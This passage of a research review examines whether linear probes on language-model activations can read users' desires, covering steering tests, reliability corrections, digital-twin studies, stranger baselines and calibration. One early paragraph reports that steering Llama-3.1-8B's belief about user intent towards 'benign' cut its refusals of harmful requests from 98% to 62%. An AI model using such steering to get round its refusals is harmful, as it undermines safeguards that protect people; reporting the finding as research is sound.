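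In another test, they found small sets of neurons linked to France, India and South Korea and turned them up by hand. The model's answers about the user's country shifted, and so did the decoder's readings, although it had never been trained on such edits. Since the user's text hadn't changed, this is some evidence that the decoder isn't just guessing from that text. It's not conclusive, because turning up the France neurons may also make the activations look like those of a message about France.

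Holmov and colleagues steered a model's beliefs about whether a user's intent is benign or adversarial. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests without steering, and 62% when they pushed its belief towards "benign". Random pushes of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did changing its belief about the user's gender. The model's view of the user's intent evidently influences whether it refuses.

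The same experiment shows that causal tests can establish that a model uses a representation, but not that the representation is true. When the researchers edited the activations, nobody's intentions changed and the belief they inserted was usually false, yet the model acted on it. If a hundred people send the same sentence hoping for different things, steering has the same effect on the replies to all of them.

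Steering also doesn't prove that a direction is labeled correctly. Cheng and colleagues expected that steering a model toward the assumption that users seek objectivity would make its replies less sycophantic, but the replies became more evasive instead. The researchers warn that their directions may capture features of language that only correlate with an assumption.

### When the reply misses what the activations contain

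A model's behaviour doesn't always reflect its beliefs, so a researcher can't skip the follow-up questions and just look at the reply. In Kwon's experiment, the probe decoded the wish for recognition with 100% accuracy, but Qwen2.5-3B honoured that wish, by not offering unrequested feedback, in only 65% of its replies.

Three of the six models behaved like this, with rates of 57% to 65%. The other three honoured the intent in 82% to 93% of replies. The probe's accuracy was 100% on all six, despite these differences. The measure of honouring relied on a list of feedback phrases, but three human raters who checked a sample of the replies mostly agreed with its results.

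Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards recognition at a late layer could close the gap, raising the rate from 0.65 to 0.98. None of 48 random directions separated the two kinds of reply as well as the steering direction did. Telling the model plainly about the intent raised the rate to 0.93. A vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 0.45, perhaps because the model treated it as a further invitation to help.

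Kwon concludes that the model represents the intent and often fails to act on it. That is plausible, but the results also fit the more cautious reading that the probe found information from which the model had drawn no conclusion. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a representation as a belief only to the extent that the model uses it, and in 35% of these replies the model apparently didn't. Steering shows that a related direction can drive the reply, but not that it normally does. At layer 24, where the probe was already perfect, steering had almost no effect (0.67), while at layer 28 it raised the rate to 1.00. Kwon notes that this ordering is also common for features that models do act on, so it doesn't show which reading is right.

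On the two Qwen models with the gap, steering towards recognition also cut the share of replies that gave feedback to senders who had asked for it, from about 80% to about 10%. For the contrast between wanting support and wanting help, random directions worked about as well as the learned one, so Kwon reports no causal effect there.

On either reading, the first reply is a poor measure of the model's belief, because the model may tend to offer feedback whatever it believes about the sender. Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback to about 21 of the 60 senders who wanted recognition. A researcher who took those replies as evidence of the model's beliefs would conclude that the model had misjudged about 21 people and that the probe had misread the model each time. The diary request avoids this problem because it gives the model nothing to critique.

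## Scoring agreement with a particular person

A study with a probe reading and a self-report for each person can count how often the two match, but that count is hard to interpret by itself. Self-reports contain errors, so even a perfect probe would fail to match some of them. People also want many of the same things, so a probe with no information about the writer would still match her self-report fairly often.

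### Reliability and the best possible score

Treat each recorded answer $X$ as the person's true position $T$ plus random error $E$. The reliability of the answers is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between people:

$$\rho_X = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

A researcher can estimate reliability by asking the same people the same question twice. If nobody's desire has changed and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability.

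Suppose people rate how much they want criticism from 1 to 7, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.64. The ratings then correlate with what people really want at $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$, so a perfect probe would score 0.80. The psychologist Charles Spearman devised a correction for this:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{probe}} \times \rho_{\text{report}}}}$$

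A linear probe always gives the same output for the same message, so $\rho_{\text{probe}}$ is 1 for a single message. If the probe's output correlates with the ratings at 0.48, the corrected correlation is $0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60$.

The correction depends heavily on the reliability estimate. With a reliability of 0.49, the same 0.48 would become 0.69, and with 0.81 it would become 0.53. A retest two weeks later suits a standing preference. A passing want may be gone by then, which would lower the reliability estimate and make the corrected score too high. For a passing want, it is better to ask twice in one sitting, with different wording and unrelated questions in between. However, people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make the correction too small.

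Spearman's formula also assumes that errors in the reports are unrelated to errors in the probe. If the writer poses as a tough-minded author in both her message and the survey, the correction inflates a score that was already too high. A study should therefore publish the raw correlation next to the corrected one.

High reliability isn't evidence that a measurement is right. A probe that always outputs "praise", for example, is perfectly repeatable. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), language models answered surveys as invented respondents, and 23 of 31 were at least as repeatable as real people.

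### Simulations scored against people's own consistency

Much of the experience with this kind of scoring comes from *digital twins*, language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Scoring them poses the same problem as scoring probes.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The participants answered the survey themselves, then again two weeks later. The simulations matched 68.85% of people's first answers, and people matched their own first answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gave the study's headline result, a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

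In a revision from November 2026, Park and colleagues reran the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added more comparisons:

| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Simulation given only demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
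| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer would give a normalised accuracy of $59.3 / 79.5 = 0.75$, so a figure like 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. Measuring improvement over that baseline is more informative. The best simulation covers 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the baseline and people's own consistency, or about two thirds. Demographics alone cover about one point.

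People's own consistency isn't a true upper limit on how often a probe can match their reports, either. If people report what they want correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two reports from the same person match 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). A perfect probe would match 90% of reports. A probe that matched 82% would have a normalised accuracy of 1 but still be wrong about one person in ten.

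Later studies have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographics, 0.734 for a model told nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. For each of the 164 outcomes, the paper also correlated the twins' answers with people's answers across participants. These correlations averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone.

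Full information improved the correlation without improving accuracy, which is possible because the two measure different things. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins with more information might predict 3 and 5. Both pairs of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

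Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, subtracted the average human answer to each question before scoring, leaving only each person's differences from the average. In the dataset that Peng and colleagues based their twins on, 61.2% of the variance in those differences was stable when people answered again. The twins' predictions accounted for 5.28% of the variance, or about 9% of the stable part. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that, by the usual scoring method, twins from the same dataset reached 87.7% of people's own consistency. Most of that high score evidently comes from predicting how people in general answer.

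Park and colleagues' revised results show knowledge of individuals. Their best simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. These results may differ from Peng and colleagues' because the information about each person was more closely related to the questions. Park and colleagues' best simulation was given people's other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new topics. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within one dataset, where the twins captured a fair amount of what was distinctive in people's views on policies but almost nothing of what was distinctive in their answers to questions outside that task.

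*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) may be the most relevant of these studies to a desire probe. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had four models fill in a personality questionnaire from a person's own Facebook posts. The models weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and their predictions for people with very high or very low scores often stayed near the middle. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Still, everyday writing may contain little about the trait a researcher wants to measure.

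### Which way to correlate

Researchers who measure several desires per person can compute a correlation across people for one desire, or across desires for one person. The second correlation can be high even for a probe that doesn't distinguish people at all, because some desires are stronger than others in nearly everyone.

Park and colleagues' participants also played five games with real money, such as deciding how much to give a stranger. When each person's choices were compared across the five games, simulations given only demographics correlated with the real choices at 0.56, and simulations given interviews at 0.48. When different people's choices were compared within the same game, the correlations were 0.04 with demographics and 0.11 with interviews. The demographic simulations mostly captured which games lead people to hand over larger amounts.

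The gap is even larger in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026). Two automatic methods for inferring psychological traits from posts gave profiles that correlated at 0.71 on average within a post, but their scores for any single trait correlated at only 0.06. The paper attributes the low figure to calibration, but a correlation doesn't change when one method's scores are uniformly higher or more spread out, so it looks more like real disagreement. A claim about which people want criticism has to be checked using the correlation across people.

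### Comparing the person with a stranger

The most direct test of whether a score depends on the individual is to score the same readings against the wrong people. Suppose a probe agrees with people's own reports 70% of the time and with a randomly chosen other participant's report 62% of the time. Then 8 points are specific to the person. Here is how that could happen with 100 people:

| | Wants praise | Wants criticism |
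|---|---|---|
| **Probe outputs "praise"** | 60 | 20 |
| **Probe outputs "criticism"** | 10 | 10 |

The probe is right about 70% of people. It outputs "praise" for 80% of people, and 70% want praise, so its output for one person would match what a randomly chosen person wants $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$ of the time. Cohen's kappa divides the probe's 8-point improvement over this chance rate by the largest possible improvement, 38 points, which gives 0.21.

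Always answering "praise" would also be right about 70 people. This probe does carry some information about individuals, but an assistant that used it to choose replies would make as many mistakes as one that always assumed people wanted praise. The study has to include both comparisons, because a probe that does better than the stranger comparison may not do better than always giving the most common answer.

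Ahn and colleagues ran a stranger test on Peng and colleagues' twins by reassigning each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study. The share of individual differences the predictions explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% across 10,000 reshuffles, so the original predictions did contain a little information about specific individuals.

The choice of stranger affects the result. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), giving a model a written profile of the right person raised its score by 0.35 over no profile. A random other person's profile raised it by 0.15, and the profile of someone from a distant culture and period lowered it by 0.25. The right profile's advantage was therefore 0.20 over the random person's and 0.60 over the distant stranger's. A stricter test for the writer would use strangers of her age and gender who also shared a short story. If the probe agreed with them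 66% of the time, half of its 8 points would come from her group or her topic.

Shared taste can raise scores when the labels are choices between replies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether models that score replies could pick the better of two when the better one depended on a user's stated needs. The models were right 70% to 75% of the time without seeing anything about the user, because replies that suit one person also tend to be clear and helpful to anyone.

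In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how individual people would rate things like the toxicity of a chat, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. They gave the models either a person's demographics, some of her earlier ratings, or a *value profile*, which is a short description of her values that a language model wrote from those ratings. On the large datasets, demographics helped little except with political opinions, where party affiliation was informative. Earlier ratings helped most, and the value profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in those ratings.

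People in the same demographic group differ a lot, and the differences are stable enough for a person's past ratings to predict their later ones. If desires about replies work the same way, beating a demographic baseline is a weak test. A probe meant to read a standing preference should also beat predictions based on the person's earlier choices.

A simple baseline can be hard to beat. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a film site's recommender correctly predicted which of two films a member would later rate higher 56.1% of the time. A baseline that used only the member's usual generosity and each film's general popularity was right 57.5% of the time. The members themselves, guessing before they watched, were right 71.6% of the time, so much about their tastes was predictable that the recommender didn't capture.

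### Measuring two desires by three methods

A probe can agree with self-reports about one desire because it detects something broader. A probe for wanting praise that responds to warmth may give high readings for people who want praise, but it will also give high readings for people who only want a long chat. The researcher has to measure at least two desires to detect this problem.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and examining all the correlations together. *Convergent validity* means that different methods agree about the same trait. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different traits don't agree too much. Here is an invented example with 200 people. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and the bold ones compare the same desire across methods:

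| | Praise, probe | Chat, probe | Praise, survey | Chat, survey | Praise, choice | Chat, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Praise, probe** | (0.90) | | | | | |
| **Chat, probe** | 0.62 | (0.88) | | | | |
| **Praise, survey** | **0.45** | 0.30 | (0.64) | | | |
| **Chat, survey** | 0.28 | **0.32** | 0.20 | (0.66) | | |
| **Praise, choice** | **0.40** | 0.26 | **0.48** | 0.12 | (0.60) | |
| **Chat, choice** | 0.25 | **0.29** | 0.14 | **0.46** | 0.18 | (0.58) |

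All the bold figures are clearly above zero, so there is some convergence. Campbell and Fiske also require each bold figure to exceed the correlations between different desires measured by different methods. The probe passes this test easily for praise (0.45 against 0.28 and 0.30 in the survey comparison) but only just for chat (0.32 against the same two figures).

The probe fails the next requirement, that a measure of one desire should correlate more with another method's measure of that desire than with the same method's measure of a different desire. Its readings for wanting praise and wanting a chat correlate at 0.62, higher than either correlates with the survey or the choices. The two desires correlate only weakly in the survey (0.20) and the choices (0.18). The probe is therefore probably picking up something that both kinds of message share, such as warmth, which a study that reported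 only the 0.45 would have missed.

The last requirement is that the traits, here desires, show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods measure them. This test is informative only with at least three desires.

Failures like this were common among the psychological tests that Campbell and Fiske reviewed. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty. Their courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with their honesty ratings, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

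The methods also have to be independent. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. A probe and an outside annotator both use the same message, so agreement between them is closer to reliability than to validity.

### Is the probe reading what the model prefers?

Models have preferences of their own, in the sense that they reliably choose some tasks over others. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two models pairs of tasks, recorded which task each model chose, and fitted a score to every task. Linear probes on the activations at the end of the task prompt predicted the scores of new tasks with correlations of about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

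That is also a natural place to put a desire probe. If a model likes celebrating birthday presents more than criticising portfolios, a probe trained to separate people who want praise from people who want criticism could learn the model's preference instead, because the preference signal is strong and easy for a linear probe to find. Gilg and colleagues didn't study users' desires, so their results don't show how often this happens.

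Messages where the person's self-report differs from the model's preference can help show which of the two the desire probe tracks. If the probe mostly follows the model's preference on those messages, it isn't measuring what the person wants. Correlating the desire probe with a preference probe isn't enough, because a model trained to please people may well prefer to give them what they want, and the two probes would then agree even if the desire probe worked correctly.

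The researcher can also change the model's preferences while keeping the writer's message the same. Gilg and colleagues found that instructions such as "you adore cheese" shifted their probe's scores along with the model's choices. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe switched from scoring harmless tasks higher to scoring harmful ones higher. For a desire probe, the instruction could be "you love giving harsh criticism". The writer's desires haven't changed, so a large change in the decoded desire would suggest that the probe is picking up the model's preferences instead. The instruction should not mention users, because that might also change the model's belief about the writer.

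### When each person sends several messages

Suppose 200 people send five messages each and the probe is right about 61% of the 1,000 messages. If all the messages were independent, the 95% margin would be

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{1000}} \approx 0.03$$

or 3 points either way. But if the probe misreads one of the writer's messages, it is more likely to misread her others. Let $m$ be the number of messages per person and $r$ the correlation between the probe's successes on two messages from the same person. The effective sample size is

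$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the effective sample is $1000 / 3 \approx 333$ and the margin is about 5 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 66%. Collecting more messages from the same people hardly helps, because the effective sample cannot exceed $200 / 0.5 = 400$. A thousand people with one message each would bring the margin back to 3 points.

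A correlation this high also implies that the probe's accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points, so the average describes few people well. The probe is right nearly every time for some people and almost never for others. We would expect this if people's wants are stable and the probe responds to their habits of style. Five messages are too few to tell how accurate the probe is for a particular writer, but the study can still report how accuracy is spread across its participants.

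For anything more complicated than a single accuracy, the easiest method is a *bootstrap* over people. The researcher draws 200 participants at random with replacement, keeps all of each person's messages, recomputes the score, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the confidence interval. For a comparison such as own report against stranger's report, the researcher should recompute the difference in each round. Park and colleagues resampled participants, and in one test of whether their simulations stereotyped people, they resampled the questions too. A desire study that uses only a few stories or topics should also resample those.

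### Calibration and the option to answer "unknown"

A logistic probe outputs a probability, but accuracy depends only on whether that probability is above or below the threshold. A probe is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that among all the messages for which it outputs 0.8, about 80% of the senders want praise. The usual overall measure of the probabilities is the Brier score, the average of $(\hat{p} - z)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probe's probability that the sender wants praise, and $z$ is 1 if the sender wants praise and 0 if they want criticism. A lower score is better.

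Calibration alone is not enough, because a probe can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one person from another. If seventy of a hundred people want praise, a probe that outputs 0.7 for everyone is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. The *Brier skill score* measures the proportional improvement over such a constant forecast. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations given only demographics were very well calibrated but had a skill score of 0.03. Those given interviews and survey answers were nearly as well calibrated and had a skill score of 0.28.

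Probes trained on synthetic personas will often need recalibrating. If half the personas want praise but 70% of real people do, the probe's probabilities for praise will be too low, even if both groups write in the same way. Adding $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ to the probe's logit, $w \cdot h + b$, would fix that. If real people also give weaker hints about what they want, the researcher has to refit the probabilities on real self-reports, using people who aren't in the final test.

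With calibrated probabilities, a probe can decline to answer. Suppose a correct reading is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and "unknown" scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if

$$\hat{p}_{\max} > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

where $\hat{p}_{\max}$ is the probability of the likelier desire. If a mistake is four times as bad as a correct reading is good, the probe should answer only above 0.8. For the people who all send "Here is my first short story", the best possible probe outputs 0.7, so it should answer "unknown" every time. A forced answer would be a guess about the writer based on what other people want.

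The study should then report how often the probe makes a prediction and how often those predictions are right. An overall accuracy of 61% on 1,000 messages could mean 85% on 300 of them and about 51% on the other 700, and such a probe would be quite useful if it made no prediction on the 700. The study should also score the wording baseline on the same 300 messages, since they may just be the ones in which people say outright what they want.

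"Unknown" describes the evidence in the message, while the survey's "I have no preference" describes the person. If the writer has no preference and the probe answers "unknown", the study shouldn't count that as a correct reading of her desire.

The probe should also abstain in some cases where its probability is high. A linear probe can output 0.99 for a message unlike anything in its training data, because $w \cdot h + b$ can be large for reasons unrelated to desire. The researcher should check calibration separately on new topics and styles, and on messages whose senders reported a desire that doesn't show in the text.

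## How well existing studies meet these standards

The checks described so far come down to seven questions that a reader can ask about any published probe:

1. Is the target a desire, or some other fact about the user, such as her age?
2. Did the person supply the label, through a self-report or a choice?
3. Did the person write the text that the probe reads?
4. Is there a wording baseline?
5. Did the test use people or phrasings that were absent from training?
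6. Did the researchers measure the model's belief separately from the probe's output?
7. Is the reliability of the label known?

The table below applies these questions to nine studies, three of which are new to this report. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) tests whether probes can detect a user's gender, race and class from names, jobs and tastes. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compares conversations with and without demographic hints. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compares a model's internal arrangement of demographic groups with how those groups answer surveys.

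"Not reported" means the study contains no information on the point. "Assigned" means the researchers set the label themselves, so it has no reliability to estimate.

| Study | A desire? | Label from the person? | Person's own text? | Wording baseline? | People or phrasings held out? | Model's belief measured separately? | Reliability of label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No | Only in the user study | Only in tests on real users | Not reported | People, in tests on real users | Steering only | Not reported |
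| Neplenbroek and colleagues | No | No | No | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Assigned |
| Choi and colleagues | No | Yes, on PRISM | Yes, on PRISM | Not reported | People | Yes | Not reported |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | No | No | No | Not reported | Phrasings, in follow-up tests | Steering and advice only | Assigned |
| Kwon | Yes | No | No | Yes | Phrasings | Replies only | Assigned |
| Kirin | Nearly | Yes | Partly | Length only | Neither, only pairs | Not reported | Not reported |
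| Yan and colleagues | No | No | No | Not reported | No trained probe | Recommendations only | Assigned |
| Robbani | No | From groups | No | Yes | Groups and phrasings | Yes | Yes |
| Holmov and colleagues | One attribute of 13, loosely | No | About half | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, as the label | Yes, for the model's answers |

No study has a plain "yes" in all of the first four columns. Kwon's target is a desire, but no real person had it. Kirin's labels come from choices made by real people, but they were paid raters. Choi and colleagues have real users, self-reports and a separate record of the model's belief, but their target is gender rather than a desire.

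A study can get a "no" without being flawed, because it may have had a different aim. Holmov and colleagues, for example, set out to read the model's beliefs, so they had no reason to survey anyone. The gaps matter when a reader takes such a study as evidence that probes can detect what people want.

The lack of wording baselines is harder to excuse, because they take little computation. Only two of the nine studies have one. *How High Is 0.6?* later supplied the missing baseline for the probes of Chen and colleagues.

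### Associations that match national statistics

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on four open models, using 2,500 invented messages in which the user states a gender, race and class. Each message also mentions someone else with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probe has to learn whose attribute it is. A desire study could use the same design by having some senders mention what their friends want. The probes' AUC was at least 0.99 for the three larger models.

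The researchers then gave the models messages that only hinted at these attributes and compared the probe readings with outside records. Magistral's gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names in US Census data with an AUC of 0.989. Across 50 occupations, the three larger models' gender readings had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in each job. The class readings correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.40 to 0.70.

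They also used an earlier survey in which 398 Americans placed 59 items, such as opera, trucks and steak, on scales of gender, race and class. Among the pairs of items that the survey clearly separated, GPT-OSS's probes put 80.3% in the same order as the respondents did for gender and race, and 68.3% for class.

These associations also appear in models' behavior. When GPT-5's stored notes mentioned a sport associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male one of two jobs in 82.7% of cases. Yet it refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman".

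This is good evidence that the models have absorbed real demographic patterns, but the comparison doesn't test whether the probe is right about individuals. All 25 messages about a given job say, in different words, that the user does that job, so the probe can't distinguish the men who do it from the women. Its readings could match the workforce statistics perfectly and still be wrong about every man in a mostly female job.

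*Tracing the Latent Threads (2026)* describes a probe trained on indirect signs of race in patient records. The probe linked "White" with Russia because Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients in that dataset. Most White people elsewhere don't speak Russian, so a probe like this could misread them.

### Why a group match doesn't validate a reading of one person

Suppose there are five equally large groups of writers, and the shares who want praise are 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. A probe recognises each writer's group and outputs that group's share. Across the groups, its readings correlate with the truth at 1.00. Across individual writers, the correlation is

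$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between people}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.005}{0.21}} \approx 0.15$$

because most of the disagreement about praise is between people in the same group. Every reading is also above 0.5, so the probe outputs "praise" for everyone and is right 70% of the time, exactly as if it had ignored the messages.

Group statistics can still help researchers rule out probes without surveying anyone. If two groups want different things but the probe's average readings for them are the same, something is wrong with the probe. Passing this test is weak evidence that the probe correctly reads an individual writer's desires.

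Robbani's study shows how much detail averaging can hide, even when the target is groups. It uses 15 waves of a Pew Research survey panel to compare 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The distance between two groups is how far, on average, one group's responses would have to move along the answer scale to match the other's. Robbani then prompted Mistral-7B with a description of each group, measured the distances between the resulting activations, and correlated the two sets of distances.

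After correction for the search across the model's 1,024 attention heads (small components that move information between tokens), the best head's correlation with the survey distances was about 0.6 for groups defined by age or party, and 0.21 to 0.32 for those defined by race or religion. The controls are unusually thorough. Similarity between the group names alone correlated with the survey distances at 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani removed that influence, one head, fixed for all comparisons, still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 in five of the six kinds of group. Robbani also estimated the reliability of both sets of distances, and from this put the highest achievable correlation at 0.84 to 0.96.

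So the model has a fairly accurate map of which groups think alike. The map turned out to be almost useless for individual questions. Robbani trained probes to predict each group's answers and compared them with two alternatives. Here are the average errors for the age and party groups:

| Source of the prediction | Distance from the group's real answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.300 |
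| Best probe | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups' real answers | 0.133 |

The probe is clearly more accurate than asking the model, but the most accurate prediction ignores which group is answering. When Robbani ranked the groups on each question, the probe's ranking on that head correlated with the true order at only −0.05 to 0.07, although survey noise would have allowed more than 0.8. The probe had mostly learned how people in general answer each question. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports the same pattern in models' written answers, which were often close to the survey average but rarely recovered the differences between groups.

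If a correlation can be 0.6 over hundreds of questions but nearly zero on any one of them, we can learn very little about one writer on one evening from a group-level score. Averaging the groups' survey answers over many people also removes most of the noise that would be present in a study of individuals.

### Hints with a neutral twin

Yan and colleagues used a design close to Kwon's matched pairs. For each of 50 scenarios, GPT-4o wrote a five-turn conversation with one demographic hint per user turn, such as a cultural reference or a bit of slang, and a neutral version on the same topics. Both ended by asking for five films. Instead of training a probe, the researchers measured how far the hints moved the activations at the end of the request:

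$$s = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{hints}} - h_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{request alone}} \rVert}$$

They compared $s$ with how much the recommended films changed. They measured that change using the films' plot summaries and whether GPT-4o associated the films with the hinted group. The highest correlation across five models and nine kinds of hint was 0.87. Hints that a user was Black or a child changed the films on every model, and the correlations for these hints were mostly strong. Hints that a user was White did not reliably change the films, and the correlations were weak.

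At the strongest setting, subtracting the race direction from Qwen3-8B's activations lowered the share of race-associated films in its recommendations by 9 to 13 percentage points. The activations therefore seem to influence the recommendations. But Yan and colleagues avoid claiming that the model infers anyone's race. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black culture because Kwanzaa is the topic, and the study's design can't distinguish this from the model having a belief about the user's race.

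The same ambiguity would affect desires. A message that mentions an editor may get a more critical reply whether or not the model infers that the sender wants criticism. The measure $s$ is also only a magnitude, so it can't be used to identify which desire a message points to, and it requires a neutral twin, which a real person's message doesn't have.

### What a user believes, several turns later

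The nearest thing to a desire study with a wording baseline, apart from Kwon's, concerns factual beliefs. Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, had GPT-5-mini play users who thought that a claim was true, thought it was false, or weren't sure. The 121 claims included common myths, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. After the opening message, the conversation wandered off topic for three to six turns and came back with a neutral question. Linear probes on Qwen3-8B then predicted the user's view, and the test used claims that were absent from training:

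| Where the probe reads | Probe | Wording baseline |
|---|---|---|
| End of the opening message | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| End of the final question | 81.7% | 57.9% |

The 24-point gap in the second row probably arose because the off-topic turns obscured the useful words and lowered the baseline's score. A word counter given only the opening message would presumably still score about 86%, which is better than the probe. So the result isn't evidence that the probe picks up more about the user than can be inferred from the wording.

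Kamdar's study shows that the model retrieves the user's view when the topic comes up again. When Kamdar stopped the final position from drawing on the opening message and retrained the probe, accuracy dropped to 38–40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The model was apparently looking up the answer in the earlier text rather than carrying it through the conversation. Steering had no reliable effect on the replies. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how well any of this works on real people.

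### From demographics to desires

Most of the evidence in the table is about demographics and may not carry over to desires. A person's gender and age are the same in every message, so each name, job or hobby they mention adds to the evidence, but their wish for praise may last one evening and affect one sentence.

Training text also contains many demographic associations that models can learn. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled OLMo's training text and found that the share of women among the people described in each job correlated at 0.80 with the probe's gender readings. Training text can teach a model that nannies are usually women, but it seldom records desires that writers left unstated.

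User attributes closer to desires may be harder to tell apart, too. The only attribute in Holmov and colleagues' list that resembles a desire is whether the user seeks truth, confirmation or persuasion. They don't single it out, but they compared four related attributes: benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, and a conversational style. In all three models, the directions for these four nearly coincided, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean the same direction). A probe for one of them would probably respond to the other three, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske's matrix is meant to detect.

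And even a perfect demographic reading may say little about what one member of the group wants, as the five groups of writers show.

On the other hand, desires might be easier to probe than demographics. To continue a conversation sensibly, a model has to work out what a message is for, while it can often ignore the sender's age. Kwon's probe scored 0.99 on the base versions of two models, before any training as assistants, so learning to predict text may be enough to produce the signal. Demographic results can't show whether desires are easier or harder to probe.

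### The missing study

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that scores an activation probe of a desire against the same person's own report, with a wording baseline, though one may exist. Kirin's study comes closest, because its labels are real choices by people who had taken part in the conversations.

Two other studies come close to meeting these standards. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) decodes a model's belief about which flights a user prefers, but scores it against the calculations of an ideal Bayesian assistant rather than a traveller's own report. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) uses activations to predict psychological facts about the people who wrote the texts, but not what they wanted.

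One obstacle is cost, nearly all of which goes to participants. Kwon's basic experiment runs on an ordinary processor, but the final test alone needs about a thousand people for a margin of error of 3 points. Others must supply the training data and the repeat answers for estimating reliability. PRISM recruited 1,500 participants, so recruitment on this scale is possible. It is harder to find people who have just finished something and care about the reply, because someone paid to chat may mainly want to finish the task.

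Privacy is a more awkward problem. Kwon, Yan and colleagues, and Holmov and colleagues all avoided it because, as their ethics statements say, they collected no new data from real users. A desire study has to link each person's messages to their private answers, and other researchers need both the messages and the answers to check the wording baseline. Removing names doesn't make such data safe to publish. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme case, one conversation was enough to infer 15 of 21 personal attributes correctly. Publishing activations instead of text may not help much, since they can contain nearly all the information in the text. It would be safer to keep the data private and let outside researchers submit classifiers to run on it.

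As Kwon notes, the companies with the most advanced models don't let outsiders see the models' activations, which is why Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could test GPT-5 only through its answers. The companies themselves could hold back a reply, ask the user what she was hoping for, and immediately score a probe against her answer, but outsiders couldn't check the result.

This obstacle matters less if the claim is about the person, because her message and self-report don't depend on which model the researcher probes. A participant could chat with her usual assistant and donate the conversation, and the researcher could run the text through an open model and probe that. This would show whether a probe can detect what she wanted, although it wouldn't show what her own assistant believed.
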